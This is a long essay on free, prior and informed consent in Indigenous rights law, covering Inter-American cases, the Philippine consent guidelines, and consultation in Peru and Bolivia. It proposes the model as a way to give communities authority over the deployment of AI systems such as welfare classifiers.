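# Free, prior and informed consent as a model for community authority over AI deployment

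## What free, prior and informed consent means and where it comes from

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is a rule of international human rights law about decisions that affect Indigenous peoples. Before a government licenses a mine on a people's land, moves the people elsewhere or passes a law that affects their rights, it must seek their collective agreement through institutions they choose themselves. The rule originally centered on land, and most disputes over it still involve mines, dams, oil wells and logging. It now also appeals to those who want people subject to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as welfare claimants or drivers passing a police camera, to have a say before it is deployed.

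No single definition of an Indigenous people covers every case. *Free Prior and Informed Consent*, a manual from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) for people who run development projects, uses four criteria: the people identify themselves as Indigenous, have ancient ties to a particular territory, voluntarily maintain a distinct culture, and have suffered dispossession, exclusion or discrimination. The manual cites a UN estimate of about 400 million Indigenous people in 90 countries.

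### What each word requires

Consent is free when people give it without being bribed or threatened. The UN Human Rights Council's *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by the Council's expert body on Indigenous rights, rules out intimidation, manipulation and harassment. It also leaves the people to decide who represents them, how the talks run and whether to continue them. Amnesty International's *Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2025), a guide for human rights researchers, treats the mere presence of security forces at a meeting as a possible threat, and counts a hint that the state might withhold health care or schooling as coercion.

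Consent is prior when the request comes before the decision. The Council's experts want talks to begin while a project is still being designed, because a sponsor who waits until the permit stage has usually settled the important details. In Amnesty International's view, a government that grants a license before opening talks has probably failed this test, and may have shown that it does not consider cancellation an option.

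To be informed, the people need to know the project's size and pace, the areas it will affect, the harm it could do, the compensation on offer and whether the project is reversible. This information has to reach them in a language they understand, and they may need their own engineers and lawyers to check it. They can then answer yes, no or yes with conditions, and under FAO's manual they can withdraw consent at any stage. According to the UN Human Rights Council's study, agreement should be explicit and in most cases written, and a general approval that leaves out later phases of the project is not enough.

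Neither an outside official nor a single member can consent on a people's behalf. FAO describes a project manager who was preparing to deliver seeds and tools to an Indigenous area after a flood. When technical officers asked for FPIC, the manager replied that the regional administrative authority had already agreed. The officers explained that this was the exact opposite of FPIC, since nobody had put the terms to the community. The right to FPIC protects things that a people holds in common, chiefly land, culture and self-government, and the UN Human Rights Council's experts conclude that individuals therefore cannot hold or exercise it. The people decide by their own customs, by consensus or by majority, so some members may have to accept a decision they voted against.

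Amnesty International gives an example of the harm a state can do by dealing with community members one at a time. Many communities own land collectively by custom, but a government formalizing this ownership may grant only individual titles. Members in desperate need then sell to outsiders, and the community's land is broken up even though nobody asked the community whether it wanted to sell.

### The legal sources

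The main binding treaty is Convention 169, adopted in 1989 by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labor agency. Article 6 requires governments to consult Indigenous and tribal peoples whenever they consider laws or administrative measures that may affect them directly. The consultation must aim at agreement or consent, but it is consultation in the strict sense, meaning that the government must ask and consider the answer but keeps the final decision. The Convention does require consent for relocation, but a government that cannot obtain it may still move people after following procedures in national law, such as a public inquiry. The treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Fifteen states in the Americas had done so by 2012, according to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights; Canada, the United States and Suriname had not.

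The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples on September 13, 2007, by 143 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four have since endorsed it. A General Assembly declaration does not bind states by itself, but the Council's experts say this one creates no new rights and only spells out, for Indigenous peoples, what binding treaties on self-determination and racial discrimination already require.

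Most of the argument over consent in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples concerns four articles, which differ in wording. Article 10 forbids forcible removal and any relocation without the people's free, prior and informed consent. Article 29 sets the same condition for storing or disposing of hazardous materials on their land, so under either article a refusal stops the proposed action. Article 19, on laws and administrative measures, and Article 32, on projects affecting land and resources, oblige states to consult and cooperate in good faith "in order to obtain" consent, but leave open what happens if a state does not obtain it.

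The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears cases under the American Convention on Human Rights, quoted Article 32 in full in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* on November 28, 2007, less than three months after the General Assembly's vote. The Saramaka are Maroons, whose ancestors freed themselves from slavery and settled in Suriname's forests. ESCR-Net's *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname* records that they are not an Indigenous community, but the Court protected them as a tribal people. Between 1997 and 2004, Suriname had issued at least four logging concessions and several mining concessions on their territory. It argued that the state owned all land and minerals and that the Saramaka had only a privilege to use the land they lived on.

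The Court held that the Convention's right to property covers land that a people owns communally by custom. A state may restrict that right only by law, for a legitimate aim, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and the people can still survive as a people. To protect that survival, the Court required three safeguards for any project: effective participation by the Saramaka, a reasonable share of the benefits, and an independent assessment of environmental and social impact before the state issues a concession. Participation ordinarily means consultation, but for large-scale projects with a major impact on the territory, the state must obtain the people's free, prior and informed consent. Suriname had partly conceded this when it told the Court that the level of consultation depends on the nature of the rights at stake.

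In June 2012 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided *Sarayaku v. Ecuador*, which concerned a Kichwa people of about 1,200 in the Amazon. In 1996 Ecuador's state oil company had signed an exploration contract with a consortium that included the oil company CGC. The contract covered 200,000 hectares, much of it Sarayaku land, but nobody consulted the Sarayaku. In the winter of 2002–03 CGC's crews loaded 467 wells with about 1,433 kilograms of explosive, felled trees, and destroyed water sources and at least one sacred site, according to the Court's official summary, *Case of the Kichwa Indigenous People of Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012). By the time of the judgment the state had removed 14 kilograms of the explosive. The Court found that Ecuador had violated the people's rights to consultation, communal property and cultural identity. It also held that a state cannot delegate the duty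 to consult to a private company, especially the company seeking to extract the oil.

Each judgment binds the state that lost and serves as authority for the other states that have accepted the Court's jurisdiction, which Canada and the United States have not. In *Sarayaku* the judges wrote that the duty to consult is a general principle of international law as well as a treaty rule, so in their view it applies even to states that never ratified Convention 169. They did not extend that status to consent. Both ENDS reported in *Ten years after ground-breaking ruling the Saramaka are still fighting* that Suriname had done little to carry out the 2007 ruling, even though it was binding.

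### Whether a people can refuse

The longest-running dispute about FPIC is whether it amounts to a veto, meaning a power to stop a project by refusing, whatever the other side's reasons.

In *Sarayaku*, Ecuador argued for the weakest reading of free, prior and informed consent before the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. It said that no rule gave Indigenous communities a "right of veto" over the state's decisions about natural resources. On this reading, a state may make the final decision as long as it consults early and honestly, tries to reach agreement, and reduces the harm where it can. Convention 169 supports this reading, as does the phrase "in order to obtain" in Articles 19 and 32 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The judgment did not settle whether the reading is correct, because Ecuador had not consulted at all and lost on that ground.

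This reading causes problems in practice. The UN Human Rights Council's study reports that Colombia held around 156 consultations between 1991 and 2012, that Indigenous peoples opposed the project in 30 percent of cases, and that 95 percent of projects reached a favorable outcome. These figures come from different submissions and may not describe the same consultations. If they do, most of the projects that met opposition went ahead, though some peoples may have agreed after winning better terms. The study also criticizes Norway's Supreme Court for citing the Sami Parliament's participation in support of a ruling, although the Parliament had not consented. Counting participation in the state's favor gives Indigenous peoples a reason not to take part in future consultations.

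Under a middle reading, the duty depends on how serious the harm is. The Declaration plainly requires consent for relocation and hazardous waste. James Anaya, a former UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, argued from these cases that the same requirement covers resource extraction within Indigenous territories and any other project with a significant social or cultural impact. *Saramaka* supports a similar reading, as does Colombia's Constitutional Court, which makes consent mandatory where a project would displace a people, store toxic waste on their land or put their existence at risk. Amnesty International calls this the "sliding-scale" approach, in which the duty to consult with the aim of obtaining consent applies in every case, and the duty to stop without consent becomes stricter as the harm grows.

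Even where the requirement for consent is strongest, a state may be able to proceed without it. Canada's Supreme Court held in *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014) that once the law recognizes a people's title, others need that people's consent to use the land. It also held that a government may override a refusal, but only if it has consulted properly, its objective is compelling and substantial for both the wider public and the Indigenous community, and the measure is necessary, proportionate and does not deprive future generations of the benefit of the land. The UN Human Rights Council's experts place the burden of proof on the state and, following Anaya, do not accept commercial profit or public revenue alone as sufficient justification.

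The weak point of a sliding scale, though, is that someone has to judge how serious a project is. The state will usually make the first estimate, and outsiders often miss the worst of the damage, as the example of individual land titles suggests. The Council's experts therefore start from the people's own view of the impact. That helps, but the dispute shifts from whether the people may refuse to whether the harm they describe is grave enough, and a court or ministry will normally make the final decision on that.

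On the strongest reading, a community's refusal is final. This reading is based on self-determination, since a people that may govern itself may reject a proposal for its own land without proving that the proposal is harmful. Something close to this happened in the Niyamgiri hills of eastern India. In 2013 India's Supreme Court affirmed the authority of tribal village councils to give or withhold consent to bauxite mining there, and kept the project's sponsors away from the meetings. Twelve councils met over more than a month and, FAO reports, decided unanimously that the mine would infringe their rights. The case shows that a state can make refusal decisive, but it rested on an Indian statute, the Forest Rights Act, and does not prove that international law obliges other states to do the same.

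The middle of the three readings has the best support in the text of the Declaration and in the case law. It gives a people less than a veto, because a government with strong enough reasons can still proceed. The UN Human Rights Council's experts and Amnesty International both object to the word "veto", which states have used to make consent sound arbitrary. Their objection to the rhetoric is fair, but a community still has to know whether its refusal will stop a project.

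### Rights for sale and rights for the taking

Guido Calabresi and A. Douglas Melamed drew a distinction that makes this choice easier to see. In a 1972 article in the Harvard Law Review, *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, they separated the question of who holds a right from the question of how the law protects it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right has to buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, an outsider may take or damage it without agreement, provided that the outsider pays compensation at a value that a court or some other public body sets. (Their third category, inalienability, covers rights that the law does not let even a willing holder sell.)

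Suppose a mine would be worth $10 million to a company, and the people in the valley would accept no less than $6 million for losing the valley. A court, which can price timber and crops but has no market price for graves, would award them $2 million. The mine opens under either a property rule or a liability rule, but the payment differs. Under a property rule, the company has to offer between $6 million and $10 million, and both sides gain. Under a liability rule, it pays $2 million and comes out $8 million ahead, while the people are $4 million worse off.

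Suppose instead that the people value the valley at $15 million. Under a property rule, no price suits both sides, so the valley stays as it is. Under a liability rule, the company still pays $2 million and gains $8 million, but the people lose $13 million, leaving the two together $5 million worse off than if nobody had dug. The liability rule does harm when the official price is far below what the holders lose. This is likely for land with sacred sites, and the UN Human Rights Council's experts accept that some such losses may be impossible to value financially.

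In these terms, the weakest reading of FPIC is a liability rule with mandatory consultation beforehand, and the strongest is a property rule. *Saramaka* combines them. For smaller projects, the state must consult the community and share the benefits, but it can proceed without consent. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights derived the benefit share from the Convention's guarantee of "just compensation" for people who lose the use of their property. For the largest projects, the court applied a property rule by requiring the community's consent.

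A right to refuse can become a right to compensation if it is enforced only after the harm is done. Sarayaku had refused the oil company, but the company went in anyway. Nearly a decade later, the Court ordered Ecuador to pay $90,000 for material damage and $1,250,000 for other harm, according to ESCR-Net's *Pueblo Indígena Kichwa de Sarayaku vs. Ecuador*. The Court ordered other measures too, but for the sites already lost, the people received compensation in an amount set by judges.

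The rule also affects negotiations that never reach a court, because a community will not accept less than it could get by refusing. First Nations in Canada signed impact and benefit agreements, which are often confidential contracts with resource companies, for 198 mining projects between 1975 and 2015. According to the UN Human Rights Council's study, some signed for mines they did not want because they believed they could not object.

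### Representation, capture and holdout

The first difficulty with a right to refuse is settling who may speak for the people and who chooses those representatives. Sarayaku could rely on its community assembly, the Tayjasaruta. Elsewhere, colonial governments broke up such institutions or scattered the people who ran them, and the UN Human Rights Council's experts admit that finding legitimate representatives can be hard. They leave the choice to the people, but ask all parties to ensure that women, young people and people with disabilities take part in it. These two demands can conflict where custom gives the decision to a few senior men.

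Capture means that the party seeking consent, or the agency running the process, gains control of the process or the people who speak in it. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' summary, CGC tried to do this in Sarayaku in several ways. It approached members directly and bypassed their organization, offered gifts, and paid some people to recruit others. It sent a medical team whose patients had to sign a list, which was later used as a letter supposedly asking for the oil work to continue. When the assembly turned down $60,000 and 500 jobs in June 2000, the company hired a firm of sociologists and anthropologists to handle community relations. Members of Sarayaku said the firm set out to divide them and even created a rival "Community of Independents" that would sign. The Court held that good faith rules out bribing leaders or setting up parallel ones.

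Developers complain about holdouts. When a project needs the agreement of several parties, any one of them can refuse, or threaten to, and so extract a high price or block something that most would accept. Calabresi and Melamed thought this problem was the best case for liability rules. If a town wants land for a park and many people own pieces of it, each owner gains by naming an inflated price, and the park may never open even though everyone would be better off with it. From outside, a holdout and a sincere refusal can look the same. Several of Sarayaku's neighbors signed with CGC, and Ecuador complained to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that Sarayaku's "lack of cooperation" had ended the contract before anyone extracted a barrel of oil. But Sarayaku wanted the company to leave and had not asked for a higher price.

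### Why the model appeals to people who govern AI

Most rules on personal data rely on individual consent, so a company may proceed once a user ticks a box. This works reasonably well when each person's data concern only that person, but they often concern other people too. Full siblings share about half their DNA on average, so anyone who uploads a genetic profile to a genealogy site also exposes brothers and sisters who never agreed to it.

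Classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as "possible fraud," weaken individual consent further. A welfare office might have 100,000 claimants, of whom 10,000 let it train a classifier on their files. Those files might show that claimants who moved house twice in a year have more payment errors than others. Because the office already holds everyone's address, it could apply the pattern to all 100,000. The 90,000 who said no would then get the same scores as if they had said yes. Drivers passing cameras that read license plates on a public road don't even get the chance to refuse.

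One claimant's refusal therefore protects almost nobody, including the claimant. But if any single claimant could stop the system, there would be 100,000 possible holdouts. FPIC is a middle course because it puts the question to the group once and gives the group's answer some force. The reasoning is similar to that for communal land, where separate sales can together destroy something that no member had the right to sell alone. However, Sarayaku could call an assembly when the oil company arrived, whereas people who moved house twice in a year have probably never met, and nobody has the authority to answer for them.

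## The Philippines: consent required by law and administered by a state agency

The Philippines wrote FPIC into law in 1997, ten years before the UN General Assembly adopted its Declaration. Under the Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act, the government may not issue a permit for any project on a community's ancestral domain, the territory the community holds by custom and long occupation, without its written consent. Alivio (2026), in *Mining, Consent, and Indigenous Rights*, an essay for the legal group SALIGAN, puts the country's Indigenous population at 14 to 17 million, or 12 to 15 percent of all Filipinos.

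The Act enforces consent through the permit system. No government agency may issue or renew a concession, license or lease until the National Commission on Indigenous Peoples certifies that the area does not overlap an ancestral domain. If it does, the commission may certify the project only with the community's free, prior, informed and written consent. Agencies may not grant new concessions while an application for ancestral title is pending, and a community may stop or suspend a project that has not gone through this process.

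The Act defines consent as "the consensus of all members", reached under customary law and without outside manipulation. Legally, this is close to Calabresi and Melamed's property rule, since a developer cannot proceed without the community's consent. But a refusal takes effect only through the commission, which is part of the same state that licenses the mines. The commission's officials decide whether land counts as ancestral domain, run the meetings and judge whether the consent was valid.

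### The procedure under the 2012 guidelines

The commission followed its 2012 guidelines for 14 years. This account draws on the Legal Rights and Natural Resources Center's *On the Draft 2026 Rules and Procedure*, which compares those guidelines with their replacement. The center is a Philippine legal advocacy group.

The process began with a field investigation. If the land was publicly known to lie outside any ancestral domain, or the investigators found that the project would not affect one, the commission's regional director issued a certificate of non-overlap. The developer then needed no consent, but had to promise to seek it if an overlap was found later. Some places were off limits even with a community's consent, including sacred grounds, burial sites and areas the community had reserved for special purposes.

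Where there was an overlap, a team from the commission held two community assemblies, both inside the domain. At the first, members heard about the project and chose the date and place of the second. Experts could then present the environmental impact assessment and their own opinions at the second assembly, and the team had to invite independent experts if any were available. The developer paid for the whole process, including the independent experts, but the commission ran it.

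The community then had up to two months to reach a decision in its own way. The developer had to stay out of these deliberations, and the commission's staff could only document them. A written resolution recorded consent, or refusal with reasons. If the community consented, it negotiated a memorandum of agreement with the developer, covering matters such as benefits and environmental safeguards. These negotiations had no deadline. The team reported under oath to the regional director, and the commission could then issue the certificate. If the developer's misconduct threatened to distort the outcome, the director could suspend the proceedings until it was resolved.

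### How developers and officials bend the process

The Kaliwa Dam case shows how much a consent vote can depend on who arranges the meeting. According to the Legal Rights and Natural Resources Center, the assembly and vote took place at a resort outside the ancestral domain. Elders said they felt unsafe there and had been told they would not get their fare home unless they voted for the dam. To claim travel expenses, they signed attendance sheets that later served as evidence of consent. CGC had used its patients' signatures in much the same way in Sarayaku.

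Leaders also face other kinds of pressure before any meeting. In *Indigenous groups wary of weakened protections in new FPIC guidelines*, Bustamante (2026) reports that Datu Oscar Mansabid Sarahan, who chairs a Matigsalug-Manobo council of elders, is concerned about offers of money, jobs and allowances. Prencess Wil Gumotao, a Tagakaulo student, asked how people could consent freely while being red-tagged, or publicly accused of communist ties. A commission official acknowledged that some businesses enter ancestral domains before obtaining consent.

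In *The looming FPIC Guidelines is an existential threat to Indigenous Peoples’ rights* (2026), the Legal Rights and Natural Resources Center counts 2.8 million hectares of Indigenous territory in conflict with mines, plantations, energy projects and other developments, equal to 51 percent of the area under formal ancestral title. The figure does not measure how often developers broke the consent rules.

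### Two mining companies at Brooke's Point

Brooke's Point is a town of more than 70,000 people in southern Palawan. In mid-2022 the commission was asking its Indigenous Pala'wan residents to consent to two projects at once, a nickel mine run by Ipilan Nickel Corporation and exploration by MacroAsia Mining Corporation. In July, PCIJ, a Philippine investigative newsroom, reported that three assemblies were planned in each of six villages and that residents complained of meetings almost every day.

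Officials had disagreed about whether Ipilan needed consent. The government had awarded the mining contract, covering 2,835 hectares, to another company in August 1993. In 2006 the director of the commission's Ancestral Domains Office wrote that the mine was exempt because the contract predated the 1997 Act. The original company went through a consent process that year anyway, and Ipilan, which took over the concession, applied again in 2017. Neither attempt produced a certificate. Grizelda Mayo-Anda, an environmental lawyer who attended two of the 2022 assemblies, said mining nevertheless began in 2017. In May 2022 a later director of the same office concluded that Ipilan did need consent, because the government had amended the contract in 2000, after the Act took effect, and extended it from 2018 to 2025.

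The Pala'wan were therefore voting on a mine that already existed, and they could not find out what a yes vote would cover. The commission's work order mentioned only the existing contract, but a company representative told one assembly that the process concerned a renewal running from 2025 to 2050. Nelson Somra, a *panglima* (tribal leader), wanted the company to answer first for having operated without consent.

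At the second assembly in the village of Ipilan, the commission told members to vote by going up onto the stage. PCIJ reported 256 votes in favor and 217 against, or 54 percent to 46. Romeo Melnocan, a panglima from the village of Barong-Barong, said that the Pala'wan customarily decide by consensus, not by vote, and that a project should wait as long as anyone objects. Under that rule, the 217 votes against meant that the assembly had not consented.

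A consensus rule gives holdouts power, but here they were 217 of 473 people, nearly half. The Act leaves the choice of rule to the community's customs, and the 2012 guidelines allowed the commission's staff only to take notes at this stage. The staff instead imposed a vote, which produced a majority for the mine from a divided assembly.

The meetings also drew complaints about who got to speak. Maica Saar, a young Pala'wan who had observed them for more than a month, said they lacked legitimate Indigenous representatives and independent experts. Eframil Landuan, 22, said that critics of the mines got no chance to speak and that people insulted him when he tried. The commission and the companies had not responded to PCIJ's questions when it published.

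Ipilan's parent company, Global Ferronickel, defended itself in a June 2022 letter to the commission. Its president, Dante Bravo, argued that the 1993 contract made the mine exempt and that the 2006 process had been voluntary, "to maintain communal harmony." He concluded that both companies had complied with the law by taking part in consultations. The UN Human Rights Council's experts criticized Norway's Supreme Court for similar reasoning. Without a certificate there was no memorandum of agreement, so the Pala'wan received no royalties or other share of the benefits.

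Local government could not stop the mine either. Mayor Jean Feliciano shut it down after residents complained, but in 2021 the national Ombudsman, who investigates misconduct by officials, ruled for the company and suspended the mayor. Voters elected Feliciano vice mayor the following year.

The dispute over MacroAsia reached the Supreme Court. As Alivio recounts, the company had sought consent in the villages its mine would affect directly, but the commission denied it a certificate after questions arose about two others, Aribungos and Barong-Barong. MacroAsia eventually accepted that these two needed a separate consent process, and said it had carried one out in 2022. On November 12 of that year, the communities in all the affected villages issued a joint statement approving the mine. The commission and the company settled in February 2023, and the Court approved the settlement that August,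 closing the case without deciding whether the original process was flawed or whether the commission had been right to refuse the certificate.

Because the commission refused, two villages got a consent process that the company had not given them. The quality of that process is less clear. Four months before the joint statement, Nolsita Siyang, who represents women in Aribungos, had told PCIJ that MacroAsia could not say how many rivers, households and people its plans would affect. When residents asked the company for a study, it told them to file a request. MacroAsia may have answered their questions by November, but the Court approved the settlement without examining whether the consent was free or informed.

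### Four categories of project

In April 2026 the commission circulated a draft to replace the 2012 guidelines, which had generally required the full process for any project affecting an ancestral domain. The draft sorts projects into four categories, and the commission's regional director decides which category each project belongs in.

| Category | Typical projects | Whose agreement the developer needs | Time to reach consensus |
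|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large mines, large energy projects, projects that require relocation | Representatives of households | 30 working days |
| B | Mineral exploration, quarries, small-scale mining | Elders and leaders whom the commission has validated | 7 working days |
| C | Farming, tourism or buildings that the community itself initiates or requests | No formal decision; officials confirm that the community knows about the project | None |
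| D | Schools, clinics, village roads, non-commercial research | Nobody's; officials review documents | None |

Some sorting of projects is reasonable, since a village that wants a clinic should not have to go through the procedure for an open-pit mine. But when the commission classifies a project, it also decides who can refuse it. Suppose that 250 of a community's 300 households oppose exploratory drilling, while seven of its twelve elders support it. If the households decided, the drilling would fail. In category B, where the elders decide, it could go ahead, especially if the commission, which also validates the elders, approved those seven and left out some of the other five.

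Exploration is particularly important because large mines usually start with it. The 2012 guidelines required the full process before exploration began. Under the draft, a company could enter the land and drill with the agreement of a few leaders, and the households would have a say only when the company returned with plans for a mine. The Legal Rights and Natural Resources Center also warns that outsiders could get a project into category C by persuading a few residents to write letters requesting it. Biodiversity surveys fall into category D, although the 1997 Act requires consent for access to a community's biological resources and traditional knowledge.

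The households' power in category A is also limited. A majority of the representatives present may decide, so the kind of vote Melnocan objected to at Brooke's Point would be accepted. If they refuse, the developer can ask the regional director to reconsider. The draft treats the signed memorandum of agreement, rather than the community's own resolution, as the main evidence of consent. A community that refuses does not sign a memorandum, and the draft, unlike the old guidelines, does not define a resolution of refusal.

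The draft also gives developers much of the commission's work, including planning the meetings, arranging the venues and writing the final report. If the commission does not act on that report within 30 working days and has no justifiable reason for the delay, the project counts as approved. A complaint about bribery or coercion does not pause this deadline, though it may void the certificate later. The draft also removes the independent experts and the ban on projects at sacred and burial sites.

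Another change affects mines like Ipilan's. Under the 2012 guidelines, a certificate of non-overlap required a finding about the land itself. The draft allows a certificate based on property rights that existed before the Act. A company with an old contract could use this to avoid the consent process, even on land that a community has always occupied. Under the draft, such a certificate does not waive the community's right to FPIC, but the company may have dug up the land by the time the community has proved its claim.

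### Adoption and the commission's defense

The commission approved the new guidelines on May 1, 2026, according to Bustamante. They may have taken effect later, because the Legal Rights and Natural Resources Center was still urging the commission on July 23 not to promulgate them. By October, one of the commission's regional officials was describing them as current practice.

The approved rules keep several of the most disputed parts of the draft. Gregorio reports in *NCIP defends revised rules on securing IP consent* that communities must convene assemblies within ten days of learning about a project, and have 30 days to reach consensus on a large project and less time for a smaller one. Ryan Jay Roset, a lawyer at the Legal Rights and Natural Resources Center, objected in October to lighter assessments for some projects, exemptions for others, and what he called "consent by bureaucratic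 default."

Nancy Catamco, who chairs the commission, said that the changes respond to problems with the 2012 guidelines and follow more than a decade of review and consultation. Her list of reforms includes an online transparency system, stricter disclosure by developers, clearer rules on conflicts of interest, and a duty to comply with FPIC throughout a project. Several of these could make capture harder. However, Amnesty International's Philippine section told Gregorio that the commission can only investigate violations and recommend action, while enforcement stays with whichever agency approved the project. It also disputed that consultation had been adequate, as did leaders from 19 tribes who gathered in Quezon City in August, according to the Legal Rights and Natural Resources Center's *Indigenous rituals waged to deter new FPIC Guidelines* (2026).

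Licelle Pineda, an engineer who handles FPIC at one of the commission's regional offices, told Bustamante that the agency is "heavily undermanned" and that some applications take up to three years, partly because developers fail to complete the requirements. She said that communities still have about 60 days to deliberate and can still say no. Developers now organize the assemblies and prepare the financial plans, while the commission's staff attend and check compliance. Pineda did not expect the new guidelines to solve the staffing problem, which she thought would require more people and more local offices.

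Developers can fairly complain about a three-year wait, especially when a community might have agreed in three months. But Sarahan said that his people's own process could also take three years, because it involves rituals, prayer and dreams. A fixed deadline cuts short the community's deliberation as well as the bureaucratic delay.

Default approval changes who benefits when the commission is slow. Previously, a project could not lawfully begin without a certificate, so delay protected the land. Now, if an overworked office misses its deadline, a project may go ahead based on a report the developer wrote. The safest remedy for the staff shortage would have been to hire more people, or at least to treat a missed deadline as a refusal.

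### Refusal outside the official process

Some communities have resisted projects outside the legal consent process. In the Cordillera region, Macli-ing Dulag led opposition to a dam on the Chico River and was killed in 1980, 17 years before the Act gave communities a legal right to withhold consent. His death led to the project's cancellation, according to the Inquirer editorial *Eroding indigenous peoples’ rights*, although developers have since proposed new projects on the river.

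People still block roads even though they now have that right. In May 2026, members of the Bugkalot and other tribes put up a barricade in Kasibu, Nueva Vizcaya province, to oppose mineral exploration by North Luzon Mineral Resources Corporation. Police broke it up on August 28 and arrested 11 people, according to Human Rights Watch's *Philippine Police Arrest 11 Indigenous Rights Protesters* (2026).

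The next large test of the consent requirement may be Pax Silica, a planned 1,620-hectare hub for AI and semiconductor manufacturing at New Clark City, north of Manila. The Bases Conversion and Development Authority, a state body, is planning the hub with US backing. It could affect farms and ancestral land where hundreds of Ayta families live. Eco (2026), in *Will the new FPIC guidelines fast-track the Pax Silica hub*, describes the case of Mandor Matias, an Ayta farmer who grows rice and vegetables with relatives on about three hectares. On July 15, employees of the authority came to the house with a paper to sign and an offer of 30 pesos per square meter, about $14,100 for the whole plot. They did not explain why they wanted the land, and Matias learned about the hub from social media. He refused to sign because signing would look like accepting the payment.

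An unexplained offer to one farmer is the kind of individual dealing that FPIC is supposed to prevent. The Act can protect the Ayta as a group only if the commission treats the site as ancestral domain. Gumotao, the Tagakaulo student, was concerned that officials could use the lack of a formal title to justify taking the land. The Act's protection does not depend on a title, but the developers would not need the community's consent if the commission certified that the site did not overlap with any ancestral domain.

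## Peru and Bolivia: consultation without a right to refuse

Peru and Bolivia have both ratified Convention 169 and routinely consult Indigenous peoples about oil, gas and mining. Unlike the Philippines, neither country makes a permit depend on a community's written consent. Peru's law leaves the final decision to the state. Bolivia's wording is stronger, but a comparison of consultations on mines and oil projects in Peru, Bolivia and Mexico found that all of them had ended in approval.

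### Peru's law of 2011

Convention 169 took effect in Peru in 1995, but the country had no consultation law until 2011. In 2008 President Alan García issued nearly 100 decrees to bring Peruvian law into line with a trade agreement with the United States, without consulting Indigenous people. Amazonian organizations objected that some of the decrees would speed up deforestation, and they blocked roads, rivers and pipelines. On June 5, 2009, police broke up a roadblock of about 3,000 people near the town of Bagua. The violence killed 23 police officers and 10 civilians, according to *Getting it Right* (Sanborn and Paredes 2015). Congress passed a consultation law in 2010, but García vetoed it. His successor, Ollanta Humala, signed one in Bagua in September 2011.

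The law, which the Ministerio de Cultura's *Ley del derecho a la consulta previa a los pueblos indígenas* (2023) reproduces in full, covers legislation, permits and development projects that directly affect an Indigenous people's collective rights. The agency that wants to issue the measure runs the consultation. It decides which peoples the measure affects, publicizes the plan, explains the likely consequences, gives the people time to discuss it among themselves and then meets their representatives. An agreement binds both sides, and either can enforce it in court. If the two sides don't agree, the agency must protect the people's rights, but the state makes the final decision.

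Under the implementing regulation, published in the official gazette, El Peruano (2012), the agency may issue the measure despite a refusal, and the lack of agreement does not count as a breach of the right to consultation. For a project, the regulation requires consultation before the decision that allows work to start or the state to sign a contract. The whole process can last at most 120 days, as Schilling-Vacaflor and Flemmer report in *Conflict Transformation through Prior Consultation* (2015).

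Perupetro, the state company that negotiates drilling contracts, usually runs consultations about oil. The culture ministry advises and keeps the official database of Indigenous peoples, but it cannot penalize an agency that ignores the law. Indigenous organizations had wanted a ministry for Indigenous affairs to run consultations, because they expected an agency promoting a project to push it through.

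The government consulted Indigenous organizations on the regulation itself through a commission of 16 vice-ministers and six Indigenous and peasant organizations. Four of the six organizations walked out, saying they would not return until the government changed or replaced the law. The other two continued, by then facing 18 vice-ministries, and the talks ended with 28 points in dispute. The executive imposed its own version on 24 of them. Schilling-Vacaflor and Flemmer found that it also dropped some agreed points, although the law makes agreements binding, and added 13 provisions it had never discussed with the organizations. The two researchers expected consultations like this to do little to settle conflicts over mines and oil wells, and thought some might make them worse.

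Many communities could not even count on being consulted, because García and Humala both said publicly that the peasant communities of the Andes were not Indigenous. A military government had labeled these communities "peasant" in the 1970s, and many of their members identify more readily with a place or a language group than with the word "indigenous." In surveys, between 7 and 75 percent of Peruvians identify as Indigenous, depending on the questions asked.

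The definition mattered most for mining. Sanborn and Paredes report that by January 2015 the government had begun 16 consultations and completed nine. All were with Amazonian peoples and none concerned a mine, although as many as 40 mining concessions involved resources under land that Indigenous peoples owned or occupied. No consultation had ended without agreement. By October 2017 the state had issued final decisions after consultations on three mining projects, according to a list cited by the legal scholar Alva-Arévalo. The law does not apply to permits granted or other decisions made before it took effect. Indigenous organizations had asked for it to apply from 1995, which would have reopened the approval of some of Peru's most important mines and oilfields.

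### Bolivia's gas rules and the Gran Chaco plant

In Bolivia, Indigenous organizations helped write the consultation rules for oil and gas. Article 115 of the 2005 hydrocarbons law makes consultation compulsory and requires the state to respect the resulting decisions. Torres Wong (2019), in *El peligroso nexo entre la industria extractiva*, credits the government of Evo Morales with starting systematic consultations in 2007, but notes that the same government restricted the right to consultation in 2015.

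Torres Wong's book on Bolivia, Peru and Mexico classes Bolivia's system as one with an Indigenous veto, according to Morel's (2019) review, *A diez años del «Baguazo»*. The wording of Article 115 gives this some support. However, a community can use such a veto only if the state consults it, and the rules leave officials plenty of room to avoid doing so. The hydrocarbons ministry has to consult before the environment ministry approves a project's impact study, but only for Category 1 projects, which have the highest environmental impact. Even then, a community counts as affected only if it holds communal title to the land.

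The Gran Chaco gas plant in southern Bolivia failed both tests. It cost an estimated $500 million, and its planners expected it to be the third largest of its kind in Latin America. The site was next to communities of the Yaku Igua *capitanía*, an organized group of 18 Guaraní communities, some of which lived by farming and raising livestock. The communities near the site expected the ministry to consult them, as it had consulted Guaraní communities about other projects. An early assessment by the land-reform agency had put the plant on Yaku Igua land, and the *capitanía* had received documents placing the project in Category 1.

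Officials then reclassified both the plant and its site. The environment ministry put the plant in Category 2. The state oil company reported that the site was titled private land, and the city of Yacuiba declared it part of its urban area, outside the Guaraní's communal territory. In April 2012 the environment ministry issued the license without a consultation. Either reclassification was enough to remove the neighboring farmers' right to a hearing, even though the plant would affect their farms just the same.

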